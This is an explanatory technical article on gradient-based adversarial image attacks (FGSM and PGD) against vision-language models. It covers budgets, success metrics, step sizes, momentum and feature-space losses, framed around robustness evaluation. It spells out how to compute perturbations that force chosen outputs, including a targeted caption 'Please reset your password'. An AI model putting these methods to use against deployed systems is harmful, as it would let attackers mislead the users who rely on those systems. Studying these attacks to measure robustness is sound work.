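# Targeted and untargeted gradient-sign and projected gradient descent attacks on vision–language models: perturbation size and convergence failures

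## What is being attacked and how success is measured

A vision–language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text, usually a question or an instruction, and produces text. People use VLMs to caption photographs and answer questions about them, and increasingly to operate software from screenshots. Like other networks that process images, VLMs are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are changes to the pixels that an attacker computes to alter the output. These changes are often too small for a person to notice. Two standard ways to compute them are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel once, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the pixels many times in small steps.

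Researchers developed both methods between 2014 and 2017 to attack image classifiers, networks that pick one label from a fixed list. They began applying gradient-based attacks to large VLMs in 2023. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2023) describes attacks on the open model OpenFlamingo that use full access to its weights. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) describes perturbations computed on smaller public models and tested on larger ones.

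Much of this research uses attacks to measure robustness. A successful attack proves that a perturbation of a given size can break the model. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the model may be robust or the search may have stopped before finding a perturbation that works. Either result means little unless the reader knows what the attacker could change and what the experimenters counted as success.

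### From pixels to text

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers (red, green and blue) between 0 and 255. Most current VLMs process an image with an image encoder, then a projector, then a language model, according to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making VLMs more efficient. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a useful example because *Corrupted but Correct* (Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of each stage for the images attacked in that study.

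Those images measured 448 by 448 pixels, or 602,112 numbers with three colour values per pixel. The encoder divides the image into 1,024 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and converts each patch into a vector (a list of 1,280 numbers). Over 32 layers it mixes information between patches, so that the vector for a patch of horse's mane also reflects the field around it. The projector then combines each two-by-two block of patches into a single vector, in the format the language model uses for words. Researchers call the resulting 256 vectors visual tokens because the language model processes them much as it processes the prompt's tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

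Google's Gemma 3 takes a larger image, 896 by 896 pixels, and averages its 4,096 patches down to the same 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). OpenFlamingo feeds image features to the language model through extra layers instead of placing them in the text sequence. In all of these designs, a small change in a pixel passes through every stage and slightly alters the output probabilities.

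The language model generates its reply one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, 152,064 of them in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. As Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, explains, the software then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text so far, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text y, given an image x, is therefore a product:

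p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(y_L | y₁, …, y_{L−1}, x)

Here y₁ to y_L are the tokens of the text. Every factor also depends on the prompt, which the formula omits for brevity. Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.5, "herd" 0.4 after "A", and "of" 0.9 after "A herd". The three-token opening then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18.

We can run a model on this formula in two ways. In free generation, the model predicts each token from the context and the tokens it has already chosen, as in ordinary use. In teacher forcing, the experimenter supplies a fixed text and computes the probability of each token given the tokens before it in that text. For example, if the text is "Please reset your password", teacher forcing computes the probability of "reset" after "Please", even if the model would have started with "A" on its own.

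Attackers need teacher forcing because gradients cannot pass through the discrete choice of a token, as Ran and Zhao (2026) explain in *MissClick*, a study of models that click on items in screenshots. When the text is fixed in advance, no tokens have to be chosen, and the probabilities vary smoothly with the pixels. Ran and Zhao therefore compute their perturbations under teacher forcing but judge success on free greedy generation, with the reference text withheld. A perturbation can do well under teacher forcing and still fail when the model generates freely.

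### Gradients and white-box access

To search for a perturbation, an attacker needs a single number to increase or decrease. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a given text, so less probable text has a higher loss.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is a list with one entry for each colour value in the image, 602,112 entries in the Qwen example. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes when that value alone increases slightly, so a positive entry means that increasing the value raises the loss and a negative entry means that it lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes the whole list in one backward pass from the loss to the pixels. Developers use the same procedure in training to adjust a network's weights, but an attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to change the image.

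The attacker needs the model's weights because the backward pass runs through them. Ran and Zhao define this white-box access as full access to the architecture and weights, with the ability to compute gradients with respect to the input. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access. The attacker changes neither the model nor the user's instruction. One practical complication is that VLM software resizes and rescales an image before the encoder receives it. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) rewrote that step in differentiable form for each model tested, so that the gradient reached the original pixels.

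An attacker without the model's weights can only estimate the gradient. Zhao and colleagues estimated it by submitting 100 randomly altered copies of the image at each step and comparing the answers. This method is slow and the estimate is noisy, so an evaluator who wants to know how badly a model can fail has good reason to start with white-box access.

### The perturbation budget

Write δ for the change added to the image and ε for the budget, the most that any value may change. The usual constraint is

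‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where the symbol on the left, the ℓ∞ norm, stands for the largest absolute entry of δ. The perturbed image must also stay within the valid pixel range. The limit applies to each value separately, so all 602,112 of them may use their full allowance at the same time.

Researchers report ε on two scales, which makes mistakes easy. Zhao and colleagues keep pixels on the 0–255 scale and set ε = 8. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1 and start at ε = 0.05. This is the larger budget, equivalent to 12.75 on the 0–255 scale.

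| Budget | Brightness levels | Share of the range | How authors describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1 | 0.4% | "imperceivable" (Schlarmann and Hein) |
| 4/255 | 4 | 1.6% | "hardly visible" (Schlarmann and Hein) |
| 8/255 | 8 | 3.1% | "visually imperceptible" (Zhao and colleagues) |
| 0.05 | 12.75 (about 13) | 5% | "visually indistinguishable" from the original (Zini and colleagues) |
| 16/255 | 16 | 6.3% | "large" (Schlarmann and Hein) |

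At a budget of 1/255, an attacker can lower each value in an ordinary 8-bit image by one level, raise it by one level, or leave it unchanged. Zhao and colleagues call 8/255 the most common budget in the literature. "Imperceptible" is a loose term if it covers changes from one brightness level to almost thirteen. Schlarmann and Hein keep to 1/255 and 4/255 because they consider attacks on honest users, who must not notice that the image has been altered. An evaluator who only wants to compare two models has less need for such small budgets.

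### Targeted and untargeted goals

Schlarmann and Hein gave OpenFlamingo a photograph that it captioned "A herd of horses grazing in a field" before any attack. An untargeted attack on this image is designed to make the correct caption improbable, and it succeeds if the model produces any incorrect caption. With a perturbation of 1/255, the caption became "A giraffe in an enclosure is attempting to drink from a bucket." With 4/255, it became "Pitbull getting a flu shot".

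In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make one particular output probable. In one of Schlarmann and Hein's experiments, the target was the caption "Please reset your password". Any caption without that sentence counts as a failure, even if it describes the image wrongly, as the giraffe caption does.

Broken output also counts differently for the two goals. For a photograph of giraffes in a zoo, one of the untargeted attacks at 4/255 made the model repeat the words "spider web" over and over. That is an untargeted success, though it would be useless to an attacker who wanted the model to output a specific message. Ran and Zhao explicitly count a reply that the software cannot convert into screen coordinates as a success for the untargeted attack and a failure for the targeted one.

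The term "targeted" covers two rather different requirements. Schlarmann and Hein require the model to output a fixed string. Zini and colleagues pick a second photograph as the target and require only that the model's description fit it, which many sentences could do. For instance, the model might describe a picture of a tank as an ambulance.

### Measures of success

For untargeted attacks on captioning, Schlarmann and Hein report CIDEr, a score that compares a generated caption with captions people wrote for the same image. It counts shared words and word sequences and gives more weight to those that are rare across the dataset, so "horses" counts for more than "a". The score starts at 0 and has no fixed upper limit. OpenFlamingo scored 84 on unperturbed photographs from COCO, a standard collection of captioned images, when its prompt contained no example images. Human captions shuffled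 among the wrong images scored about 3, so a model scoring that low is captioning no better than chance. CIDEr has no threshold that separates success from failure on a single image, and it doesn't show what caption the attacked model produced.

For question answering, the corresponding measure is accuracy, or how closely the model's answers match those given by people. Before any attack, OpenFlamingo scored about 35% on one of Schlarmann and Hein's two question sets and 18% on the other, so many of its wrong answers after an attack would have been wrong anyway. Ran and Zhao avoid this problem by attacking only the tasks that a model got right beforehand, which were 1,071 out of 1,272 for one of their two models.

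Targeted attacks need a different measure of success. The strictest common one is exact match, which Schlarmann and Hein apply by counting an attack as successful only if the output contains the complete target caption. A near miss such as "Please reset the password" would fail. Exact match is unambiguous and easy to automate, but it can miss partial success. When Arokiaraj and colleagues used the target "A coconut." on 200 images, the target keyword appeared somewhere in the model's free output for at least 38 of them. The researchers report that an exact-match count would have been zero.

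Embedding similarity is more forgiving because it gives credit for paraphrases. Zhao and colleagues use the text encoder of CLIP (a pair of encoders trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors) to convert the model's answer and the target text into vectors, then report how similar the vectors are. But answers to unperturbed images already scored between 0.39 and 0.46 on average against randomly chosen target texts, so the baseline is not zero and there is no obvious threshold for a successful attack. Zhang and colleagues also object that such scores measure how much target content appears, but not whether the original content is gone. If the target is a cat, a caption that mentions both a cat and the horses in the original image may score well.

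The last approach uses another language model to decide whether an attack succeeded. Zini and colleagues give a small model, Granite-4.0-micro, two one-sentence descriptions and ask whether they share the same main idea, object or action. For untargeted attacks, they ask whether the descriptions differ. That comparison uses the VLM's description of the original image, not the image itself, so a caption that describes the field behind the horses instead of the horses might count as different even though it is accurate.

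Zhang and colleagues use a stricter definition of success. They ask the VLM separate questions about each perturbed image and count a success only if it names the target as the main object, confirms that the target is present and denies that the original object is there. They use a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to score the replies, but did not check its scores against human judgments. At a budget of 4/255, their attack succeeded on 38.2% of image pairs. With the same perturbed images, it would have succeeded on 80.6% if confirming the target's presence had been enough.

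A gap of that size, produced only by changing the definition, is reason to be wary of comparing success rates across papers. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that a success rate is an estimate of some underlying quantity, and that two rates are comparable only if the underlying quantities are comparable and each rate validly measures its own. They discuss attacks written as text prompts and leave aside those that use a model's weights, but their reasoning applies to the latter with little adjustment. Schlarmann and Hein's targeted rate measures how often an exact sentence appears in captions of COCO photographs. Zini and colleagues' rate measures how often a small language model finds two descriptions alike, for randomly paired photographs from a different collection and at budgets at least three times as large. A higher rate in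 one of these papers therefore does not imply that the model tested there is easier to attack.

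## How the one-step and multi-step attacks compute a perturbation

FGSM and PGD both approximately solve the same problem. In an untargeted attack, the goal is to find the perturbation δ that most increases the loss on the correct text while keeping every entry of δ within the budget ε. In a targeted attack, the goal is to reduce the loss on the target text as much as possible within the same limit. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that finding the best δ for a neural network is NP-hard. No known method solves every case efficiently, so attackers rely on the gradient. FGSM computes it once, at the original image, and PGD recomputes it after every small step.

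### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived FGSM by treating the loss as if it were linear around the image. Write g₁ to g_n for the gradient entries of the n colour values. The linear approximation is

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_nδ_n

Each δᵢ appears in only one term, and the ℓ∞ limit applies to each δᵢ separately, so the attacker can choose every entry without regard to the others. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε. If gᵢ is negative, it is δᵢ = −ε. Either way the term contributes ε|gᵢ|. The best perturbation under the approximation is therefore

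δ = ε × sign(g)

and the predicted rise in the loss is

ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_n|)

The size of a gradient entry determines how much that pixel contributes, but not how far the attacker should move it. If the limit were instead on the total squared change, changing one pixel would leave less for the rest, and the best perturbation would be proportional to the gradient.

Changes too small to see can have a large effect because the sum includes so many values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image encoders, has 150,528 values. Suppose that raising or lowering a typical value by one brightness level changes the loss by 0.00001. If the attacker moves every value by one level in the direction that raises the loss, the predicted rise is about 1.5, which makes the correct text about 4.5 times less probable. With eight levels, the predicted rise is about 12, which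 makes the text about 170,000 times less probable. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If all values have equal influence, the typical total from noise is smaller than the attack's by a factor of 388, the square root of 150,528.

Goodfellow and colleagues first made this argument for a linear model, where the output changes by εmn if n inputs have weights of average size m. The effect grows with the number of pixels, while the largest change to any one pixel stays at ε. For logistic regression, a linear model with two possible labels, FGSM finds the exact worst case. One such model, which separated handwritten threes from sevens, had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on FGSM images, with ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. People can still read the digits after this change because the images are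 almost purely black and white. The researchers also applied FGSM to deeper networks, where it only approximates the worst case. At the same ε, it caused an error rate of 89.4% in one digit classifier. Changing an ordinary photograph by about one brightness level altered the label given by GoogLeNet, a large classifier of the time.

For a VLM, with the loss computed under teacher forcing, the two forms of the attack are:

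untargeted: x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ L(x, correct text))

targeted: x′ = x − ε × sign(∇ₓ L(x, target text))

Here ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The targeted form differs from the untargeted one in both the text and the sign. Changing the sign but not the text makes the model more confident in its correct answer. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio used targeted attacks in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) because untargeted attacks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, often produced uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. They chose the label to which the classifier gave the lowest probability as the target.

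### Where the linear approximation fails

FGSM finds the best perturbation if the gradient is constant throughout the budget, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion note. In a deep network it usually isn't. A better approximation adds a second-order term:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The matrix H describes how the gradient changes as the pixels change. The linear term grows in proportion to ε, and the second-order term in proportion to ε². Doubling the budget therefore doubles the predicted gain in loss and roughly quadruples the prediction error. FGSM also moves every pixel to the edge of the budget in one step, so it can overshoot a peak in the loss and end at a lower value.

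Kurakin and colleagues observed the consequence on Inception v3, another image classifier, using 50,000 photographs. FGSM halved the accuracy at the smallest budget they tried, two brightness levels. Raising the budget to 32 levels made almost no further difference. Accuracy fell towards zero only as the budget approached 128 levels, when people could no longer recognise the photographs either. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the lack of improvement reflects a limit of FGSM rather than of the classifier. The multi-step attack in the same experiment caused more errors at every budget below 48 levels.

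The two kinds of attack also produce very different perturbations. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two perturbations in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The average similarity was 0.13 on an ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 on a version trained to resist one-step attacks.

That second network is an example of a misleading failure. Its developers had used adversarial training, which trains a network to classify perturbed images correctly. Because they used only one-step perturbations, the network could lower its training loss by becoming sharply curved around each image, which made one-step attacks ineffective without removing the weakness. In a test by Tramèr and colleagues, one-step perturbations computed on this network's own gradients caused errors on 26.6% of images, compared with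 36.3% for those computed on an unrelated network, Inception v4. An attacker with full access did worse than one without it, so the network's gradient at the original image was a poor guide to which perturbations would cause errors.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed this change while training a small classifier. Until around the 23rd pass through the training data, the average loss reached by PGD never exceeded the FGSM loss by more than 5%. Then accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, while accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero. Anyone who tested only with FGSM would have concluded that the network had become much more robust.

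Adversarial training can also have the opposite effect. In the networks studied in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), it made the loss flatter around each image, and simple attacks became nearly as effective as complex ones. The difference in effectiveness between one-step and multi-step attacks therefore depends on the network, and an evaluator can't assume it is small.

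These findings also bear on Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation for adversarial examples, that networks behave too linearly. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested this explanation on small image classifiers. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the space of possible images divides into regions and the output is an exact linear function within each one. Sotoudeh and Thakur followed a straight line from an image to its misclassified FGSM version and calculated every point where it entered a new region. The line crossed many regions, typically more than a line of the same length in a random direction, whereas under the strict linear explanation both images would lie in the same region.

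The linear account could still hold if neighbouring regions had similar slopes, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. The average error was above 250%, which is strong evidence against the linear account as a description of these networks. It doesn't undermine the simple addition behind FGSM, since the signs of a gradient can point in a harmful direction even when their predicted effect is far off. But the predicted rise in the loss is unreliable at ordinary budgets.

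### Projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take a small step, compute the gradient again and continue. Kurakin and colleagues introduced this as the "basic iterative method". Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it with random starting points under the name PGD. An attack with N steps of size α works as follows:

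1. Start from the original image, or add random noise between −ε and ε to each value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign. For a targeted attack, move it in the opposite direction.
4. Clip to the budget: if a value is now more than ε from the original, return it to the nearest permitted value.
5. Clip to valid pixels: raise anything below 0 to 0 and lower anything above 255 to 255.
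6. Record the loss, and save the image if it is the best so far.
7. Repeat from line 2 until N steps are complete, then return the saved image.

The clipping gives the method its name, because "projecting" a point means moving it to the nearest point in the permitted set. Kurakin and colleagues write both clips as one formula, where x is the original value and x′ the value after the step:

clipped value = min(255, x + ε, max(0, x − ε, x′))

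The original formulas leave out the sixth line, which is a precaution in case the last image isn't the best one. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, computed perturbations on one classifier and tested them on another. The success rate fell from 37.1% with 2 steps to 15.5% with 20. Part of that fall comes from perturbations that fit the first classifier too closely, which doesn't matter in a white-box attack. But a white-box run can also move past a good point, as a small example shows.

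Take an image of three grey pixels with values 100, 254 and 50, a budget of 4 levels and a step size of 3. The attack is untargeted and starts from the original image. Suppose that the loss on the correct answer is

L = 2 + 0.2δ₁ + 0.05δ₂ − 0.12δ₃ − 0.04δ₃²

The last term makes the loss curve as the third pixel changes. Two steps of PGD give these values:

| Stage | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Loss |
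|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 100 | 254 | 50 | 2.00 |
| Gradient | +0.20 | +0.05 | −0.12 | |
| After a step of 3 | 103 | 257 | 47 | |
| After both clips | 103 | 255 | 47 | 2.65 |
| New gradient | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.12 | |
| After a step of 3 | 106 | 258 | 50 | |
| After both clips | 104 | 255 | 50 | 2.85 |

The first pixel reaches the perturbation limit at 104. The second can rise by only one level because the maximum valid value is 255. The third decreases past the value where the loss peaks, then returns to its starting value.

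FGSM would change the pixels to 104, 255 and 46 in one step. Its linear approximation gives a loss of 3.48 if the limit at 255 is ignored, but the actual loss is 2.69, lower than PGD reached. PGD with a step size of 3 doesn't find the maximum either. If it continued, the third pixel would alternate between 47 and 50, while the loss is highest halfway between 48 and 49. Four steps of size 1 raise the loss to 2.93, almost the maximum of 2.94. Smaller steps locate the maximum more precisely, but the attack needs more of them to cover the same distance.

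### Step size and reach

A sign step moves a pixel by exactly α, so N steps can move it by at most Nα from its starting value. For an attack that starts from the original image to use its whole budget, it must satisfy

N × α ≥ ε

Ten steps of 1/255 move a pixel by at most 10/255. With a nominal budget of 16/255, the clip to the budget never takes effect, and the result describes an attack of at most 10/255. This is particularly misleading when comparing budgets. The ten steps produce the same image for budgets of 10/255, 16/255 and 32/255, and a reader could take the flat results to mean that the model tolerates larger perturbations.

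Researchers have usually chosen settings that meet this condition, though with very different margins:

| Attack | Budget | Step size | Steps | Maximum movement ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty example above | 16/255 | 1/255 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Kurakin and colleagues, at a budget of 8 levels | 8 levels | 1 level | 10 | 1.25 |
| Mądry and colleagues, handwritten digits | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.3 |
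| Mądry and colleagues, small photographs | 8 levels | 2 levels | 7 | 1.75 |
| Tao and colleagues, matching images to captions | 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Arokiaraj and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16/255 | 4/255 | 500 per stage | 125 |

Kurakin and colleagues explain that they chose just enough steps for a pixel to reach the edge of the budget while keeping computation manageable. If an attack has exactly Nα = ε and the gradient of one pixel changes sign for a single step, that pixel ends at least 2α short of the edge. A random start increases the distance the attack must be able to cover, because a pixel may begin at one edge of the budget when its best value is at the other, 2ε away. The seven-step attack of Mądry and colleagues can move a pixel by 14 levels, but the full width of its budget is 16.

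Meeting the condition is necessary but does not ensure that the attack will succeed. Arokiaraj and colleagues allowed enough movement to cross the budget many times over, but each of their steps covered a quarter of it. The worked example shows a problem that large steps can cause, and more steps of the same size would not have fixed it.

### Signs, raw gradients and momentum

In FGSM, the sign follows directly from the linear approximation. In PGD it is a choice. An attacker could instead take a raw-gradient step, which moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient entry:

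sign step: δ ← δ + α × sign(g)

raw-gradient step: δ ← δ + α × g

Mądry and colleagues preferred signs because they make the step size easier to choose. With a sign step, α is a number of brightness levels, whereas the right α for a raw step depends on the scale of the gradient, which differs between models and images. Pixel gradients are often tiny, so Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) searched raw step sizes from 1 to tens of thousands in *Rethinking PGD Attack*. Signs also help with VLMs, where the loss can be summed or averaged over the tokens of a text. Averaging divides every gradient entry by the number of tokens, which leaves a sign step unchanged but makes a raw step on a 20-token text 20 times smaller.

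Yang and colleagues compared sign steps with raw gradient steps on an adversarially trained classifier of small photographs, using a perturbation budget of 8/255 and tuning the step size for each method. After seven sign steps, 86.9% of pixel values were at the edge of the budget and the classifier's accuracy was 43.2%. After seven raw steps, 59.1% were at the edge and accuracy was 44.5%. Raw steps were ahead after the first two steps and level after the third, but then progressed more slowly because many pixels with small gradients hardly changed.

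The researchers also blame the clipping. When a raw step carries a pixel far past the limit, clipping discards the excess and loses the information that this pixel mattered more than others. They therefore kept a second, unclipped copy of the perturbation, added the raw steps to it, and clipped only the version shown to the network. This variant reduced accuracy to 42.9%, slightly lower than sign steps did. The differences are small, and plain raw steps matched or beat sign steps on some other classifiers, so signs are a practical default but not a requirement.

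The main drawback of sign steps is that they keep length α near a high point of the loss, where raw steps shrink because the gradient approaches zero. Tao and colleagues explain this by rewriting the sign step as a raw step whose size for each pixel is α divided by |gᵢ|. As |gᵢ| shrinks, this effective step size grows without limit, while the usual proofs that gradient methods converge require shrinking step sizes. They propose never letting a pixel's effective step size increase during a run. Auto-PGD, a widely used variant, instead halves α when progress stops.

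Momentum addresses a related problem, a direction that changes erratically from step to step. The version introduced in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) keeps a running total m of past gradients and takes the sign of that total:

m ← μm + g ÷ (|g₁| + … + |g_n|)

δ ← δ + α × sign(m)

The factor μ sets how slowly old gradients fade, and setting μ = 0 gives the plain method. Suppose a pixel's scaled gradients over three steps are 0.3, 0.3 and −0.1, with μ = 0.9. The running totals are 0.3, 0.57 and 0.41, so the pixel's value keeps increasing even though the third gradient is negative. Momentum is meant to steady the direction and carry the search past poor local maxima, where the loss is higher than at nearby points but lower than at some other points within the perturbation budget.

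The best evidence that momentum helps comes from perturbations computed on one model and tested on another. In one experiment by Tao and colleagues, momentum raised the success rate on a second classifier from 18.5% to 36.3%. On the classifier used to compute the perturbations, the success rate was already 99.7% without momentum, so momentum could add at most 0.3 percentage points.

*Attention Hijacking* (2026) compares plain PGD with a momentum version in targeted white-box attacks on four VLMs. On its "exact" measure, momentum lowered the success rate from 66% to 54% on LLaVA-1.5, raised it from 38% to 43% on Qwen2.5-VL, and made little or no difference on the other two. The reported spreads for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL were above 25 percentage points, much larger than either change, so these results don't show whether momentum helps or hurts.

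### Random restarts and the shape of the loss

PGD follows the gradient from its starting point, so different starting points can lead to different local maxima. An evaluator can account for this by running the attack several times from random points within the perturbation budget and keeping the best result for each image.

Mądry and colleagues studied how much PGD's starting point matters when attacking two types of small classifier, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs. They first ran PGD 20 times on the same image from different random points. The loss rose quickly, levelled off after a few steps and ended at similar values each time. They then took five images from each collection and restarted PGD 100,000 times on each image. The final losses were again close together, with no extreme outliers.

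These runs found different perturbations. The end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Along a line between two of them, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above that of a random point. The loss landscape had many separate peaks of similar height. Some of the successful perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so a single step from that image could not have found them.

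The researchers conjectured from this that no attack based only on gradients would find much better perturbations than PGD. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with higher loss might exist, but argued that these would be hard to find with gradient methods. Their conjecture helped make PGD the standard test of robustness.

Even in these experiments, accuracy fell as the attack used more computation. The adversarially trained digit classifier's accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD and 91.8% under 100 steps. Running the 100-step attack with 20 restarts lowered it to 89.3%. The CIFAR10 classifier's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

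The quick plateau was observed in untargeted attacks on small classifiers, so it is a poor guide to how many steps an attack on a VLM needs. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 colour values, against 602,112 in the Qwen2.5-VL example, and the attack succeeds if the classifier chooses any of the nine wrong labels. A targeted attack on a VLM may have to make every token of a sentence probable at once. Restarts also take much more computation for a VLM, since each step requires a forward and a backward pass through billions of weights.

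### One step against many on the same models

Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, ran both attacks on VLMs that shared a language model, Vicuna 7B, but had different image encoders. The attacks were untargeted, with one step for FGSM and 100 for PGD. The researchers tested 1,000 examples from each of six captioning and question-answering datasets. Their CIDEr scores for captions of COCO photographs, where a lower score means a more effective attack, were:

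| Image encoder | No attack | FGSM 4/255 | FGSM 8/255 | FGSM 16/255 | PGD 4/255 | PGD 8/255 | PGD 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 116.4 | 106.0 | 94.2 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 13.4 | 10.3 |
| SigLIP | 118.7 | 99.8 | 94.1 | 88.1 | 68.9 | 20.5 | 11.8 |
| DINOv2 | 104.8 | 77.7 | 81.8 | 81.4 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Trained on ImageNet | 101.6 | 71.7 | 69.1 | 62.6 | 11.2 | 5.4 | 3.1 |

At 8/255, the CLIP model kept 81% of its caption score under FGSM and 11% under PGD. PGD also lowered its question-answering accuracy more than FGSM did. On VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs, accuracy fell from 73.9% before any attack to 57.9% under FGSM and 31.7% under PGD. On OK-VQA, where the questions require outside knowledge, it fell from 59.5% to 47.6% under FGSM and 13.9% under PGD.

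FGSM also gained little from a larger budget, as it had on Inception v3 in 2016. Between 8/255 and 16/255, the CLIP model's caption score fell by less than one point. With DINOv2, the score was higher at 8/255 than at 4/255, so the attack became weaker with a larger budget. The lowest achievable score cannot rise as the budget grows, because every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. The increase therefore comes from FGSM overshooting.

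At a budget of 4/255, the DINOv2 model kept 74% of its score under FGSM but 5% under PGD, while the CLIP model kept 91% under FGSM and 77% under PGD. The CLIP model was more robust under both attacks, but an evaluator who ran only FGSM might judge both models fairly robust and miss the DINOv2 model's almost total failure under PGD.

PGD doesn't necessarily find the worst perturbation either. At 8/255, the CLIP model scored 13.4 under PGD with 100 steps, but 6.3 under Auto-PGD with the same number of steps. Bhagwatkar and colleagues don't report the PGD step size, so it is unclear whether PGD with a better step size would have matched Auto-PGD.

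The supplement to *The Power of Decaying Steps* has a second comparison, which covers two VLMs on TextVQA, a set of questions about text visible in photographs. The attacks were aimed at the image encoder. In one version of the test, the prompt contained only the question, while the other version added text that software had extracted from the photograph.

| Model and prompt | Accuracy before attack | FGSM | PGD | PGD with momentum |
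|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, question only | 47.3% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 20.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, with extracted text | 58.5% | 53.7% | 37.5% | 37.2% |
| PrismVLM, question only | 56.9% | 41.3% | 26.1% | 26.0% |
| PrismVLM, with extracted text | 61.9% | 49.7% | 31.4% | 31.6% |

PGD reduced accuracy by two to four times as many percentage points as FGSM, and momentum changed the result by at most 1.2 points. The ratio was highest for LLaVA-1.5 with extracted text, where FGSM reduced accuracy by fewer than 5 points and PGD by 21. The supplement doesn't state the budget for this test, so its figures can't be compared directly with those of Bhagwatkar and colleagues, but FGSM was much weaker than PGD on every model in both comparisons.

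## Which loss the attack follows: the output text or the image features

FGSM and PGD work with any loss that varies smoothly with the pixels. The loss on a given text is the obvious choice because the attacker wants to change the text. Many attackers instead use a loss on the image's features, the vectors that the encoder produces before the model generates text. Feature losses take less compute, but they give the attacker less control over the wording, and a badly chosen one can make a fragile model look robust.

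### Text loss through the whole model

For a text y of K tokens, the cross-entropy loss under teacher forcing, averaged over tokens, is

L(x + δ, y) = −(1/K) × [log p(y₁ | x + δ) + … + log p(y_K | y₁, …, y_{K−1}, x + δ)]

An untargeted attack raises this loss on the correct text, and a targeted attack lowers it on the target text.

The "correct text" can be a caption written by a person or the model's own answer to the original image. For question answering, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) uses the model's own answer as the reference. This removes the need for human labels, but if the original answer was wrong, the attack may push the model towards the right one.

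Computing the gradient of this loss requires backpropagation through the whole model, and most of the computation is in the language model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a common test model, the language model has about 7 billion parameters and the image encoder about 0.3 billion.

The loss also depends on the prompt, which the formula again omits. A perturbation that makes "a cat" the likely answer to "What is the main object?" may not affect the answer to "Is there a dog in this picture?"

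### Feature loss through the encoder alone

An attacker can stop the forward pass at the encoder and never run the language model. Write f for the image encoder, g for a text encoder trained alongside it (as in CLIP), t for a target text and x_t for a target image. The common objectives are:

untargeted: choose δ to maximise the distance between f(x + δ) and f(x)

towards a text: choose δ to maximise the similarity of f(x + δ) and g(t)

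towards an image: choose δ to maximise the similarity of f(x + δ) and f(x_t)

None of them requires a prompt or a correct answer, so one perturbation can be used for every question about the image. The attacker also needs the weights of only the encoder, and many VLMs reuse a public one. Zini and colleagues use the image-to-image form on several open models.

In the untargeted form, the feature distance is zero at the original image, which is its lowest possible value. The gradient there is also zero, so FGSM's single step has no direction. The attack therefore has to start from a randomly perturbed image.

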